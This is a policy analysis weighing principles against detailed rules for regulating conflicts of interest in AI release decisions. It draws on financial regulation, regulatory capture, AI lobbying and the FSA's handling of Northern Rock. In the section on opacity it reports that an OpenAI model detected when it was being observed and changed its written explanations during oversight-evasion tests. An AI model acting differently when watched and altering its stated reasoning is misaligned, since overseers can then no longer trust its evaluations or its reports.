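Firms find it hard to predict how a regulator will apply a principle. Black adds that regulators do not necessarily feel bound by earlier decisions, and that firms often accuse them of changing the law after the event. For example, Britain's former securities regulator used broadly worded duties to make firms review years of pension sales, although it had not acted while the sales were happening. The firms' complaint was understandable, as was the regulator's wish to help the customers.

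Mistakes can reverse the result of the cost calculation. Suppose, again for illustration, that each mistake costs 5. If officials and firms make mistakes in one decision in ten under the rule and one in twenty under the principle, the cost per decision rises to 0.6 for the rule and 0.85 for the principle. The rule then needs 36 decisions, instead of 18, to match the principle's total cost. If they make mistakes in one decision in five under the rule, its cost per decision rises to 1.1, which is above the principle's 0.85, so the rule always costs more in total.

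Most mistakes about recusal do modest harm, such as an officer missing a meeting unnecessarily or the firm signing a bad contract. A mistaken release could do so much harm that a government could reasonably spend a great deal on drafting a detailed rule if it prevented more bad releases than a principle would.

### Creative compliance

Firms sometimes deliberately obey the words of a rule while defeating its purpose, which lawyers call "creative compliance". A stockbroker facing the one-day limit in Black's example could combine several small orders into one large one and then take as long as it liked.

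Suppose a rule bars anyone who holds an AI firm's shares or options from signing its safety approval. The firm could get around the rule by promising the signer a large cash bonus on launch day, which would give her a strong reason to approve even though she owns no shares. Similarly, a law that required a month of outside testing for each "new model" would encourage firms to call their next model an update. A principle that commercial interests must not distort safety judgments would cover both cases.

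Principles can also cover conduct that no rule-maker thought of. Black describes how five traders in Citigroup's London office built a programme to place sell orders for government bonds on many European markets at once. They sold €12.9 billion of bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. Several markets were in disarray for days. The trades broke no detailed rule, but in June 2005 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, fined the bank £4 million for breaching two principles, which required firms to act with due care and diligence and to organise their affairs responsibly. Citigroup also had to give up its profit of £9.96 million.

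The Citigroup case is good evidence that a principle can cover conduct that detailed rules miss. The conduct was also unusually easy to detect, because the traders had disrupted markets in public. If an AI firm's managers quietly shortened a safety test to meet a launch date, the same principle would apply, but the regulator might never find out.

Kaplow accepts that detailed rules set in advance can be a problem when people are trying to evade the law. Using tax evasion as his example, he suggests that uncertainty may sometimes be useful because it makes the law harder to get around. But honest firms face the same uncertainty, and some will give up acceptable conduct because of it.

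A determined firm can exploit a principle as well, by disputing what it means. Black reports that inspectors have found detailed rules more effective than principles against unwilling firms. An inspector who can point to a required size for fire doors leaves the firm less to dispute than one who thinks it lacks "a safe system of work". Similarly, an officer with a declared stake in a supplier would find it hard to argue with a clear recusal rule, but under a principle, a firm could argue for months about whether commercial pressure had affected a release.

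### What auditors saw

Accounting offers some evidence on whether precise rules encourage gaming. Accounting standards, the official requirements for preparing a company's accounts, include some precise rules and others that leave a lot to judgement. "Earnings management" means using these standards to make profits look higher, lower or steadier than they otherwise would.

Precise standards allow managers to get the accounting result they want by designing a transaction around a threshold. Suppose a standard makes a company report a lease as debt if it covers at least 75% of a machine's useful life. A manager who wants to keep the debt out of the accounts can arrange a lease that covers 74%. With a vaguer standard, she can leave the lease unchanged and interpret the standard in her favor.

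In *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions* (Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley, 2002), 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms described 515 cases in which they believed a client had attempted earnings management. The researchers could then look separately at what managers tried and whether auditors made them correct it.

Nelson and colleagues found that managers were more likely to design transactions around a standard when it was precise, and more likely to attempt earnings management without specially designed transactions when it was imprecise. Auditors were less likely to require a correction in both cases. Attempts to reduce the current year's profit, which can make later years look better, were also more common when standards were imprecise. Precise standards therefore seem to encourage creative compliance, but imprecise ones leave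 room for other kinds of earnings management.

Auditors were also more likely to require corrections from small clients than from large ones. The survey does not show why. Larger clients may have had better arguments, or auditors may have been more afraid of losing their business. If auditors were afraid, rewording the standards would not have solved the problem.

The survey relied on auditors' memories and on their beliefs about what managers intended. It could not include attempts that nobody noticed, and all the auditors worked for one firm. The researchers did not randomly assign companies to precise or imprecise standards, so the survey cannot show whether total gaming would fall if regulators replaced one kind with the other. A follow-up paper, *How Are Earnings Managed?* (Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley, 2003), classified the attempts by method, such as the treatment of expenses or revenue.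 Because it used the same 515 cases, it does not independently confirm the survey's findings.

Gaming is also relatively easy to detect in accounting, because companies keep standard records and auditors examine them every year. With that caveat, the survey suggests different problems for the two AI duties. A precise recusal rule would probably lead people to keep holdings just below the threshold or in forms the rule does not mention. A release principle would more likely lead to a safety assessment full of generous judgements, each of which looks defensible on its own.

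### How principles become informal rules

Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, wrote her paper as the financial crisis was turning opinion against principles-based regulation. She thought both its supporters and its critics were partly right. In seven "paradoxes", she described how the approach could produce a benefit in one setting and the opposite in another.

Principles can harden into unwritten rules. The rulebook for AIM, the London Stock Exchange's junior market, did not specify what proportion of a company's shares had to be available to the public, but in practice the exchange expected at least 10%. People who worked in that market knew the figure, though a newcomer could not have found it in the rules.

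A principle leaves firms free to find their own methods, but they end up with much the same one, partly through their own choices. Because a firm may be punished for misjudging the principle, it often chooses the most cautious option or treats the regulator's guidance as binding. Consultants then sell firms similar systems.

Guidance can also make a simple duty hard to follow. The FSA had a short principle requiring firms to treat customers fairly, but it explained the principle in so many speeches and policy documents that compliance staff and their lawyers searched each new speech for signs that its interpretation had changed.

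A principle with a well-known informal meaning is already close to a rule under Kaplow's definition, because firms can find out in advance what they have to do. This removes much of the burden a principle usually places on them. But outsiders may not know about an informal rule or have a chance to object to it. If a regulator and an AI firm privately agreed on two weeks of testing for minor updates, the public might learn of it only after something went wrong.

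A regulator has to punish some breaches of a principle, or firms will stop taking it seriously. But if it punishes every misjudgement, firms will ask for detailed rules to protect themselves. Black thinks principles need a regulator that starts by negotiating and becomes tougher if the firm doesn't respond. This approach may suit a poor recusal policy, which a firm can correct before the next contract, but it suits a dangerous release less well, because the harm may come before the negotiations end.

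Principles also require a firm's compliance staff to exercise judgement as well as work through checklists. Black expects strong compliance departments to gain influence and weak ones to struggle. In a survey by the accounting firm PwC that she cites, 30% of financial institutions said their boards' incomplete understanding or acceptance of the compliance role was a significant obstacle.

Her worry about ethics is that a firm may treat a duty to act fairly as one more business risk if it is uncertain what fairness requires. The duty should encourage people to ask what is fair, but the firm may instead ask how likely it is to be caught and how large the penalty would be. An AI firm that compared the probable fine for a rushed release with the revenue from launching early would be letting commercial interests into the decision that the principle was supposed to protect.

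Black acknowledges that many of these problems also arise under detailed rules. Her paper is mainly a conceptual argument supported by examples, and she notes that there was no detailed research at the time on how firms had put the fairness principle into practice. The paper gives good reasons to expect these problems but does not show how common they are.

### The need for trust

The last paradox is that principles-based regulation can strengthen trust between firms and regulators over time but, Black argues, cannot work unless a good deal of trust already exists. A firm has to believe that the regulator will apply a principle predictably, and the regulator has to believe that the firm will try to achieve the principle's purpose.

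A recusal rule requires less trust because it is easier to check. An official can compare a register of officers' holdings with the firm's contracts and the minutes of its meetings. Officers might leave something off the register, but an omission is a fact that an investigator can establish.

A firm has to interpret a release principle before applying it, and the people who interpret it are under the commercial pressure that the principle is meant to keep out of the decision. When the evidence is unclear and a launch is worth a great deal of money, they may sincerely conclude that a shorter test is good enough.

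BlueCrest suggests that Black slightly overstates the need for trust. The FCA secured redress under Principle 8 from a firm that had challenged it before a tribunal, so a regulator with strong powers can enforce a principle without much trust. But enforcement was slow, and it worked because money could compensate the investors. Many of the harms a rushed AI release could cause would be harder to repair. To prevent them, a regulator that did not trust the firm would have to examine the decision before the launch, with enough access and expertise to reach its own view.

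## What changes when the regulated firms are few and hard to see into?

Only a handful of firms build frontier models. In one way that favours principles, because a detailed rule takes work to write and would apply to few decisions. But a regulator that depends on watching a few large firms is easier for them to influence, and a firm that knows this may do less now in the hope of a weaker duty later. Outsiders also struggle to see how the technology works, which is a problem for both principles and detailed rules.

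### Few firms make few decisions

In the earlier illustration of Kaplow's cost model, a rule became cheaper than a principle after 18 decisions. Suppose five frontier firms each make two major release decisions a year. They would reach 18 decisions late in the second year, so a rule that lasted would still become cheaper fairly soon. The result changes if the government has to keep revising the rule.

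| Design | Total cost after five years (50 decisions) |
|---|---|
| Rule that never changes | 15 |
| Rule with a yearly amendment costing 3 | 27 |
| Principle | 31 |
| Rule completely rewritten every year, at a cost of 10 | 55 |

A complete rewrite of the rule breaks even after 20 decisions, so if each firm makes two decisions a year, a yearly rewrite needs ten firms to break even. With 500 firms, the rule would save 500 a year, far more than the rewrite would use up. Having few firms therefore strengthens the case for principles mainly where the technology also changes fast, as it does for releases.

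A regulator that oversees five firms can assign a team to each, learn who really makes the decisions and remember what the managers promised last time. That should reduce mistakes in applying a principle.

American officials went further in 2026 and often did without general duties. They intervened in model releases mainly through decisions about single companies, according to *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. In June, for example, the government used export controls to stop the release of Anthropic's Fable model because of cybersecurity concerns. Gregory Allen, a technology policy analyst, compared even the written policy to letters to one company and called the lack of consistent rules a real gap. Such letters take little effort to write, but a firm that reads its competitor's letter can't tell what officials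 would demand of it, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treated the two firms alike.

### Why a regulator may give way to a large firm

Kaplow's calculation omits the problem that a firm usually knows what a precaution would cost it and the regulator doesn't, which matters more when firms are large. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014) modeled this problem in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, using bank capital requirements as their main example.

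In the model, a regulator wants a firm to take a precaution only if the benefit to the public exceeds the cost to the firm. A regulator writing a rule has to rely on an estimate of that cost, whereas one applying a principle can look at what the firm has done before deciding what the duty requires. A firm that has done too little must then catch up, which costs more than doing the work at the start.

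When firms act before the regulator gives explicit orders, the regulator can learn from their conduct how burdensome a precaution is. If most firms take it without being told to, the burden is probably small. But a large firm can also take advantage of acting first.

Suppose the precaution is to move safety decisions to a separate team whose pay doesn't depend on the launch. Say this is worth 10 to the public, and costs 6 at a firm where the change is easy and 14 at a firm where it is hard. If the low-cost firm makes the change late, the cost rises to 11, because the firm must also undo arrangements it has already made. The regulator would like the low-cost firm to make the change, for a gain of 4, and the high-cost firm not to, since the change there would lose 4, but it can't tell which kind of firm it is facing.

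Under a principle, the low-cost firm does nothing. By the time the regulator examines its arrangements, separation would cost 11 and bring a benefit of 10. A regulator that weighs costs against benefits won't require it, even if it is certain the firm could have separated earlier for 6. The firm foresees this and saves its 6, while the public loses a benefit of 10. A late change at the high-cost firm would cost 19, so the regulator wouldn't require it there either. Both kinds of firm behave the same way, so the regulator learns nothing about their costs.

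A rule fixed in advance removes the firm's reason to hold back, because nothing the firm does will change the requirement. The regulator still has to guess whether the firm's costs are low. If the chance is three in four, requiring separation gains 3 and loses 1 on average, for a net gain of 2. If the chance is even, the gains and losses cancel out. The rule is therefore worthwhile when the firm is more likely than not to have low costs.

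Kotowski and colleagues expected most industries to fall between a single firm and many small ones. Five AI firms are closer to the single-firm case. If none of them separates its teams, a regulator may conclude that separation is impractical, even if the firms haven't coordinated. Rivalry could counteract this, because a firm that has already separated its teams might want the regulator to require the same of its competitors. The model leaves out this possibility.

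### How far to trust the model

The model assumes the regulator enforces rules perfectly. But if a firm ignored the rule, late compliance would still cost 11 and bring a benefit of 10, so the regulator would have the same reason to give way. The paper answers that a regulator may be worse off if it fails to enforce a rule it has announced. This is plausible because the failure would be easy to see.

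But a regulator could build a similar reputation for enforcing a principle. Insisting on a late change loses 1 today, but if it persuades the firm to act on time at its next decision, the public gains 4. Regulators who meet the same five firms year after year therefore have good reason to insist. The model covers only one round, and it also excludes fines for doing too little, which would make holding back less attractive.

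Another assumption is that every firm must meet the same requirement. With five firms, a regulator could set a separate requirement for each and avoid making a high-cost firm spend 14 on something worth 10. But each firm's requirement would then depend only on its own conduct, giving it more reason to hold back. The American practice of deciding company by company carries this risk.

The regulator also has to know what the precaution is worth. If separation were worth 20 to the public, the regulator would require it even late and even at the high-cost firm, so holding back would achieve nothing. The model's result therefore applies best to precautions with moderate or disputed benefits, and experts dispute the benefits of most AI precautions.

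### Where the principle still wins

With many small firms, no single firm can influence the final requirement, so each acts on its own costs. In one of the paper's examples, scaled up so that the precaution has a benefit of 10, taking it costs some firms 2 and others 20, and changing course later costs 1. The regulator has no idea how many firms are of each kind. A rule requiring the precaution would lose 1 per firm on average, so the best rule requires nothing. Under a principle, the low-cost firms take the precaution and the others don't. The regulator then requires it of everyone only if more than 55% of firms have taken it. The average gain is about 1.5 per firm, after subtracting the cost of changing course. The gain would be smaller if the regulator already had a fair idea of the mix.

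A principle can also beat a rule when there is one large firm, if the cost of changing course is neither very low nor very high. In the example of the separate safety team, suppose the low cost is now 2 and the cost of changing course is 3, while the high cost is still 14. A late change would cost the low-cost firm only 5, so it has to take seriously the threat that the regulator will insist on one. Both kinds of firm therefore separate their teams at the start, and the regulator can then set a lenient requirement. The high-cost firm pays 3 to reverse the change and avoid the cost of 14. The low-cost firm keeps its separate team, because reversing the change would cost more than it saved. If the chance of low costs is again three in four, the principle is worth 5.25 on average and the rule 5.

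For AI firms, the choice between principles and detailed rules depends largely on how hard a precaution is to add later. A firm can add an independent member to its release committee in a week, so a regulator applying a principle could credibly insist on it. A safeguard that must be in place before months of training begin is much harder to add afterwards. The case for a rule fixed in advance is strongest for such safeguards, provided anyone knows what to require.

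### What opacity does to each design

Kotowski and colleagues let the regulator see exactly what precautions a firm has taken. With frontier AI that is often unrealistic.

A principle such as "test the model adequately" needs a regulator who can judge what is adequate. An official can check that a safety assessment contains every section, but to judge whether the testers looked hard enough, she needs some idea of what a better test would have found. In the opinion article *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) writes that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the companies building them, and that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. The US government has a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but it works through voluntary agreements with developers. If officials can't form their own view,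 they will tend to accept the firm's judgment of what is adequate.

A detailed rule needs facts that an inspector can verify, such as how many days a test lasted and who signed the approval. Facts about the model itself are less reliable. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the share of misaligned outcomes in one of its internal tests was 3.4%, down from 18.8% for an earlier model. But according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor in tests of its ability to evade oversight. The model had begun to detect when it was being observed and to change its explanations. A rule allowing at most 5% misaligned outcomes would pass Astra and fail the earlier model, but nobody could be sure that Astra was safer. Forcing OpenAI to disclose more would help only partly, because the company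 can't see everything about the model either.

Firms can also make themselves harder to see into. Experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gave the example of OpenAI disclosing less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. One expert worried that developers might answer official inquiries slowly or incompletely.

Penalties must be higher when inspectors miss more breaches. Suppose a firm saves 6 by skipping a required precaution. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, a fine above 12 will deter it. If they catch one in ten, the fine must exceed 60. Under a principle, the regulator must also establish that the conduct was a breach. If it succeeds in half of the cases inspectors catch, and they still catch only one in ten, the fine must exceed 120.

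Detailed rules are easier than principles to enforce at an opaque firm, but that advantage makes them look more useful than they are. A rule about the length of a test is easy to enforce because the regulator doesn't have to judge whether the test was any good, so a firm could comply in full and learn nothing about the danger.

### How firms can capture their regulator

Regulatory capture is a regulator's drift towards serving the firms it regulates. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, argues that capture is more likely where innovation is rapid, resources are concentrated and industry knows more than its regulators. Frontier AI has all of these features. Wei and colleagues use the word "capture" only when industry influence leads to a policy that harms the public interest. By that definition, a firm that persuades officials to fix an unworkable test hasn't captured them, because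 the public benefits from the change.

*Expertise* gives firms influence because officials who know they lack it ask the people who have it. Even academics may not be independent. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that the large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point worked for a big technology company or received money from one. These ties can matter even when advisers are honest, because if every adviser learned to test models in the same few companies, their way of testing may come to seem like the only sensible one.

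Firms might also overwhelm officials with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. Comparing comments of equal length, they found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. This is evidence against one form of capture, but public comments reveal little about private meetings. A firm with unique test results may also gain more by withholding them from the public file than by submitting them.

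*Hiring* creates a conflict of interest for officials themselves. An official who learns to assess frontier models becomes valuable to the firms she assesses, and few other employers need that skill as much. One expert in the 2024 interviews recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had left for a public policy job at Microsoft. Microsoft was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. The experts disagreed about how much such moves mattered at the time, but some expected more of them once there were rules to interpret. A long ban on joining a regulated firm would reduce the temptation, but it might also deter the people an agency most needs.

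Lobbying has grown quickly. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). In the third quarter, Anthropic spent another $2.11 million and OpenAI another $1.53 million, while the chipmaker Nvidia spent $2.15 million, according to company filings cited in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The headline's higher total of $7.5 million comes from a watchdog group, and the companies are hard to compare because accounting methods differ.

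These sums are tiny compared with the firms' computing bills, but some of the lobbying concerned the firms' own oversight. OpenAI discussed cybersecurity evaluations of its most advanced models, frameworks for safety supervision and antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says federal regulation is light because of the lobbying. The lobbying may well have contributed, but she acknowledges that the industry badly lost its fight to have Congress block state AI laws.

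*Dependence* on a firm's services is a less familiar channel. Tony Samp, a lobbyist whose clients include OpenAI, described the US government as a "gigantic potential customer" in PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). Once agencies rely on a model, an order to withdraw it hurts the government too. In the earlier example, suppose a late change cost 9 instead of 11. The regulator would insist on the change, for a net gain of 1. If the disruption also cost government users 2, the regulator would give way, because insisting would bring a net loss of 1. Boeing and the large online platforms have been similarly hard for governments to do without, so their cases offer a test of how regulators behave in that position.

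Firms can fight over a detailed rule while officials draft it, often in public. Under a principle, they can argue their case at every release, in meetings that outsiders don't attend. A rule loses part of its advantage if it needs rewriting every year, because firms can fight over it again each time.

### How much capture has there been?

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, before the United States, Britain or the European Union was enforcing any regulation of general-purpose AI. Experts identified agenda-setting as an important channel of industry influence in 15 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had been captured. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that would keep competitors out.

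The sample was small and excluded people then working for the model developers. One expert also thought firms weren't yet trying to build barriers to competition because they hadn't turned their products into successful businesses, which they have since done.

A later study, *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), found many more examples. It identified 249 cases matching patterns of capture in 100 news articles about AI summits and the negotiation of the EU's AI Act. The most common cases involved stories about regulation, such as the claim that it stifles innovation. Some of the patterns are plain conflicts of interest, such as officials owning shares in companies they regulate. But the articles covered events where lobbying was likely, and counting attempts at influence doesn't show how many succeeded.

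Election spending is easier to measure. Two networks of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI in the 2026 US congressional races. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national framework. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Its main arm raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

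Both companies have stressed that the groups are independent of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic also barred some of its money from being used on elections. Meta planned to put $65 million into groups working on state contests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

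Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Sledge counted $21.3 million from the two networks on that race. Bores lost, but Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

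Leading the Future's candidates won at least 41 of 48 races, though many were in safe seats. It spent $4.8 million on a Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. It also spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who became Florida's governor-elect and came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed. Brockman withdrew a second planned gift of $25 million after OpenAI's staff protested.

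So the money didn't reliably buy victories or the winners' loyalty, but it could still buy delay. A federal bill has to pass both houses of Congress and survive a possible presidential veto, and opponents can stop it at any one of these stages. In a new field, an industry that keeps Congress from creating a strong regulator doesn't need to capture one.

### Safety rules that burden rivals

Firms that ask for regulation attract suspicion too. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that leading AI companies slow down together and give outside evaluators desks in their offices. He also wanted Congress to require audits. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accused the companies of trying to form a cartel and called the proposal a possible "bid for regulatory capture".

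Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, supports Sacks by arguing that fixed costs weigh more on small firms. If an audit costs $5 million, a firm with annual revenue of $20 billion would hardly notice, but a start-up with revenue of $20 million would lose a quarter of it. The columnist adds that Amodei didn't propose stronger liability for harm, which would grow with a firm's business and so cost Anthropic more. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reports that Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic, also warned that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI favour could produce an oligopoly. His warning is harder to dismiss as self-interest because his stake would presumably gain from an oligopoly.

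The accusation of capture can also be self-serving. A forum post describes *reverse regulatory capture*, in which companies that want no regulation complain that their rivals are capturing the regulator. The fixed-cost argument is also weaker at the frontier than elsewhere. One of the experts interviewed in 2024 said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

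The firms' motives may also be mixed. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of the firms' views on safety are "very genuinely held", although he opposes letting them form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher, thinks the companies have both real safety concerns and commercial worries about cheaper Chinese models. Firms can also be right about safety while standing to gain, just as a law requiring smoke alarms saves lives and brings profits to the companies that make them.

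A legislator could keep a safety requirement and remove much of the advantage it gives to large firms, for example by exempting small developers or paying for their audits. Paying for audits is safer if small developers' models are nearly as capable as those of large firms. In September 2026, Mozilla estimated that the best openly downloadable models were a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Exempting the developers of these open models could allow a dangerous capability to reach the public a few months after the largest firms had agreed to hold it back.

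## How have principles and rules handled conflicts of interest in finance?

Before 2008, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) faced much the same problems that an AI regulator would face. It supervised some very large banks that knew more than it did about the risks they were taking, and politicians feared that strict treatment would drive their business abroad. The FSA relied heavily on principles, and in 2007 Northern Rock, a bank it supervised, collapsed. People still cite the collapse as evidence against principles-based oversight, though much of the evidence concerns how the FSA supervised the bank rather than how it worded the bank's duties.

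Finance also allows a comparison of different remedies for the same conflict. A financial adviser who earns commission has a reason to recommend whatever pays her most. Britain banned these commissions, some American states impose a broad duty of loyalty on advisers, and other schemes rely on disclosing the conflict to the client.

### The FSA's bet on principles

In 2007 the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) began calling itself a "principles-based regulator". Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, lists the FSA's reasons. Detailed rules had failed to stop misconduct such as the mis-selling of investments, and they quickly went out of date. Senior managers and small firms would find a few principles easier to read than a mass of requirements. The FSA also thought that a firm with too many rules would follow their exact wording and forget their purpose.

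The UK's Financial Services Authority kept several thousand pages of rules under its 11 principles, even though it called its approach "principles-based". The label was partly marketing, because London was competing with New York for financial business and British politicians liked to advertise a "light touch".

Black distinguishes between what a rulebook looks like and how officials use it. British Columbia's securities commission, for example, couldn't get principles into its rulebook, so it changed the way it monitored firms and enforced its existing rules. Officials who work in a principles-based way discuss the purpose of a duty with firms and judge them by results rather than paperwork. They also rely on the firm's own managers to do much of the checking.

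### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a mortgage lender that grew fast by borrowing from financial markets instead of relying on savers' deposits. When lending in those markets largely stopped in the summer of 2007, Northern Rock needed emergency support from the Bank of England, and customers queued in the street to withdraw their savings. The government nationalised it in February 2008.

The directors had a conflict of interest even if none of them engaged in self-dealing, because they profited from growth and the FSA left them to judge how much risk that growth involved.

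The FSA's supervisors were supposed to keep the bank under "close and continuous" watch, but The Independent reported that they held just eight meetings with it for this purpose between January 2005 and 9 August 2007. *FSA's many failings* (Pollock, 2008), a BBC analysis of the FSA's internal audit, reports that only one set of these meetings took place after February 2006, in April 2007. The auditors found agendas for five meetings but a typed record of only part of one.

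The supervisors had proposed a full review of the bank every two years, but their managers chose every three years. The FSA didn't require the supervisors to analyse the bank's finances in detail, which might have revealed its plans for aggressive growth and its dependence on market funding. As the business became riskier, the team entered none of the new risks in the database that might have alerted senior staff. The department responsible for big banks had also lost 20 staff in four years despite a large increase in work.

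The FSA published a summary of the audit in March 2008. In its press release, *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*, the FSA said its board still supported "more principles-based regulation" and doubted that better supervision would necessarily have saved the bank. The director of internal audit said the problem was mainly how staff had applied the framework.

That conclusion was convenient for the FSA, whose auditors answered to the board that had chosen the framework. The findings are still believable because they are specific and embarrassing to the FSA, and missing meeting records would be a failure under any rulebook. The auditors also found that Northern Rock was supervised far worse than comparable firms. This supports the FSA's explanation for Northern Rock but makes it less convincing for the wider crisis, since banks that received more attention, such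 as RBS and HBOS, also needed rescuing in 2008.

### Did the principles fail?

Lord Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in September 2008, blamed the regulator's philosophy as well as poor execution. In *The Turner Review* (2009), he called "light touch" a caricature but accepted that the FSA had believed that markets generally corrected themselves and that a bank's managers could judge its risks better than officials could. Supervisors therefore checked whether a bank had the right procedures and reporting lines, and paid less attention to whether its business model was safe. When a bank proposed someone for a key job, they checked for past misconduct but not for technical skill. Turner concluded that even where the FSA had done its job to a high standard, it hadn't been aggressive enough.

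The principles didn't require this deference. Under one of them, firms already had to maintain adequate financial resources, so a sceptical supervisor would have had grounds to challenge Northern Rock's funding.

Detailed rules also did badly in the crisis. Turner says that work on Basel II, an international standard for the capital that banks must hold, occupied many skilled staff at the FSA and the banks, leaving too little attention for the danger that a bank might run out of cash, which Basel II didn't address. In a later response to an audit about LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark that traders had manipulated, the FSA acknowledged major regulatory failure in both the international capital rules and its own supervision. Members of Parliament who examined the failure of HBOS concluded that detailed rules are "no substitute for high-quality supervision", according to Finextra's *MPs say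 FCA should lose enforcement powers after Hbos failures*.

Black's best evidence comes from a different part of the FSA. Its campaign on treating customers fairly rested almost entirely on one principle, but it was highly intrusive. Firms had to show that they achieved six outcomes, covering everything from product design to after-sales service, and had to send mystery shoppers to test their own sales staff. When some firms offered surveys of satisfied customers as proof, the FSA replied that people who can't assess a product may be satisfied with an unsuitable one. Over the same period, the share of the FSA's enforcement actions that relied on principles alone rose from 30% in 2006/07 to 44% in 2007/08.

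The FSA applied the same principles strictly to firms selling to the public and deferentially to big banks. Black explains the difference partly by politics: the public votes, and firms selling to it can't easily threaten to move their business abroad. She suggests that the FSA's problem may have been that it was not principles-based enough.

The FSA's response to the crisis also supports her. It kept its principles but changed how it supervised large banks. Hector Sants, its chief executive, said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". The FSA increased supervisory staff by 30%, and between October 2008 and January 2010 it interviewed 332 candidates for influential posts and rejected 25. It also stopped taking managers' accounts of their own firms on trust.

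Supervision seems to have failed more than the principles did, but the principles made that failure easier. Turner told Parliament that the political pressure on the FSA had been to explain why it was so intrusive, never why it wasn't looking harder at the banks' business models. A regulator enforcing a principle can yield to that pressure by asking fewer questions, and outsiders won't notice. If a rule had required every bank to hold enough cash to survive a month without market funding, the FSA could have yielded only by relaxing the rule openly or ignoring a visible breach. AI firms that governments regard as national assets would probably attract similar political protection.

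### Making a named manager answerable

Turner was sceptical of a popular remedy for bad incentives, which is to make managers share in the firm's losses. Many top managers at the firms that lost most, including Lehman Brothers, had been very large shareholders, and their stakes didn't seem to make them more careful. He suspected that dominant executives tend to believe in their own strategies, whatever their contracts reward. The same could be true of an AI executive who is convinced that a model is safe.

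Personal accountability had also been weak. The FSA didn't fine the chief executive of a publicly quoted firm until May 2008, when Paul Briant of the furniture chain Land of Leather had to pay £14,000 for letting untrained staff sell payment protection insurance. Parliament's Treasury Committee considered the FSA's checks on senior bankers little more than a formality, according to *'FSA failed dreadfully' says Treasury Committee*, a July 2009 news report.

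Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and later spread to insurers and other financial firms. A regulator must approve each senior manager before she starts work. The firm must write a statement of her responsibilities and include them in a map of who is responsible for what across the organisation, so that no important area is left out. Every year, it must check that she is still suitable and certify staff below her whose work could cause significant harm. Most other employees must follow basic rules of conduct.

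Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, if a firm breaks a rule in a senior manager's area, the regulator can punish the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. An earlier version would have made senior managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but Parliament dropped that requirement in 2016. The regime therefore has a detailed rule about who is responsible and a principle about what that person must do.

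Jes Staley of Barclays was the first chief executive fined under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, and his case involved a conflict of interest. In 2016 Barclays received an anonymous letter criticising its recruitment of a senior employee and Staley's role in it. Staley tried to find out who had written the letter. The regulators decided that, as a subject of the complaint, he should have kept his distance from the investigation, and in 2018 they fined him £642,430. They relied on a general duty to act with due skill, care and diligence and did not need a specific rule about anonymous letters.

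Fines on senior managers have remained rare, perhaps because managers have become more careful or because cases are hard to prove. Naming a responsible manager makes it harder for a firm to claim afterwards that nobody in particular took a decision, which would be useful for an AI release. But naming a manager doesn't remove the conflict of interest if that person is the executive who most wants to launch.

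### Banning commission

When a British adviser recommended a typical share fund before 2013, the client paid the fund company about 1.5% a year, and the company passed about a third of that to the adviser. On a £50,000 investment, the adviser got about £250 a year. Clients who thought their advice was free were paying for it through the fund's charge. Other products paid advisers nothing, so an adviser who recommended one gave up income.

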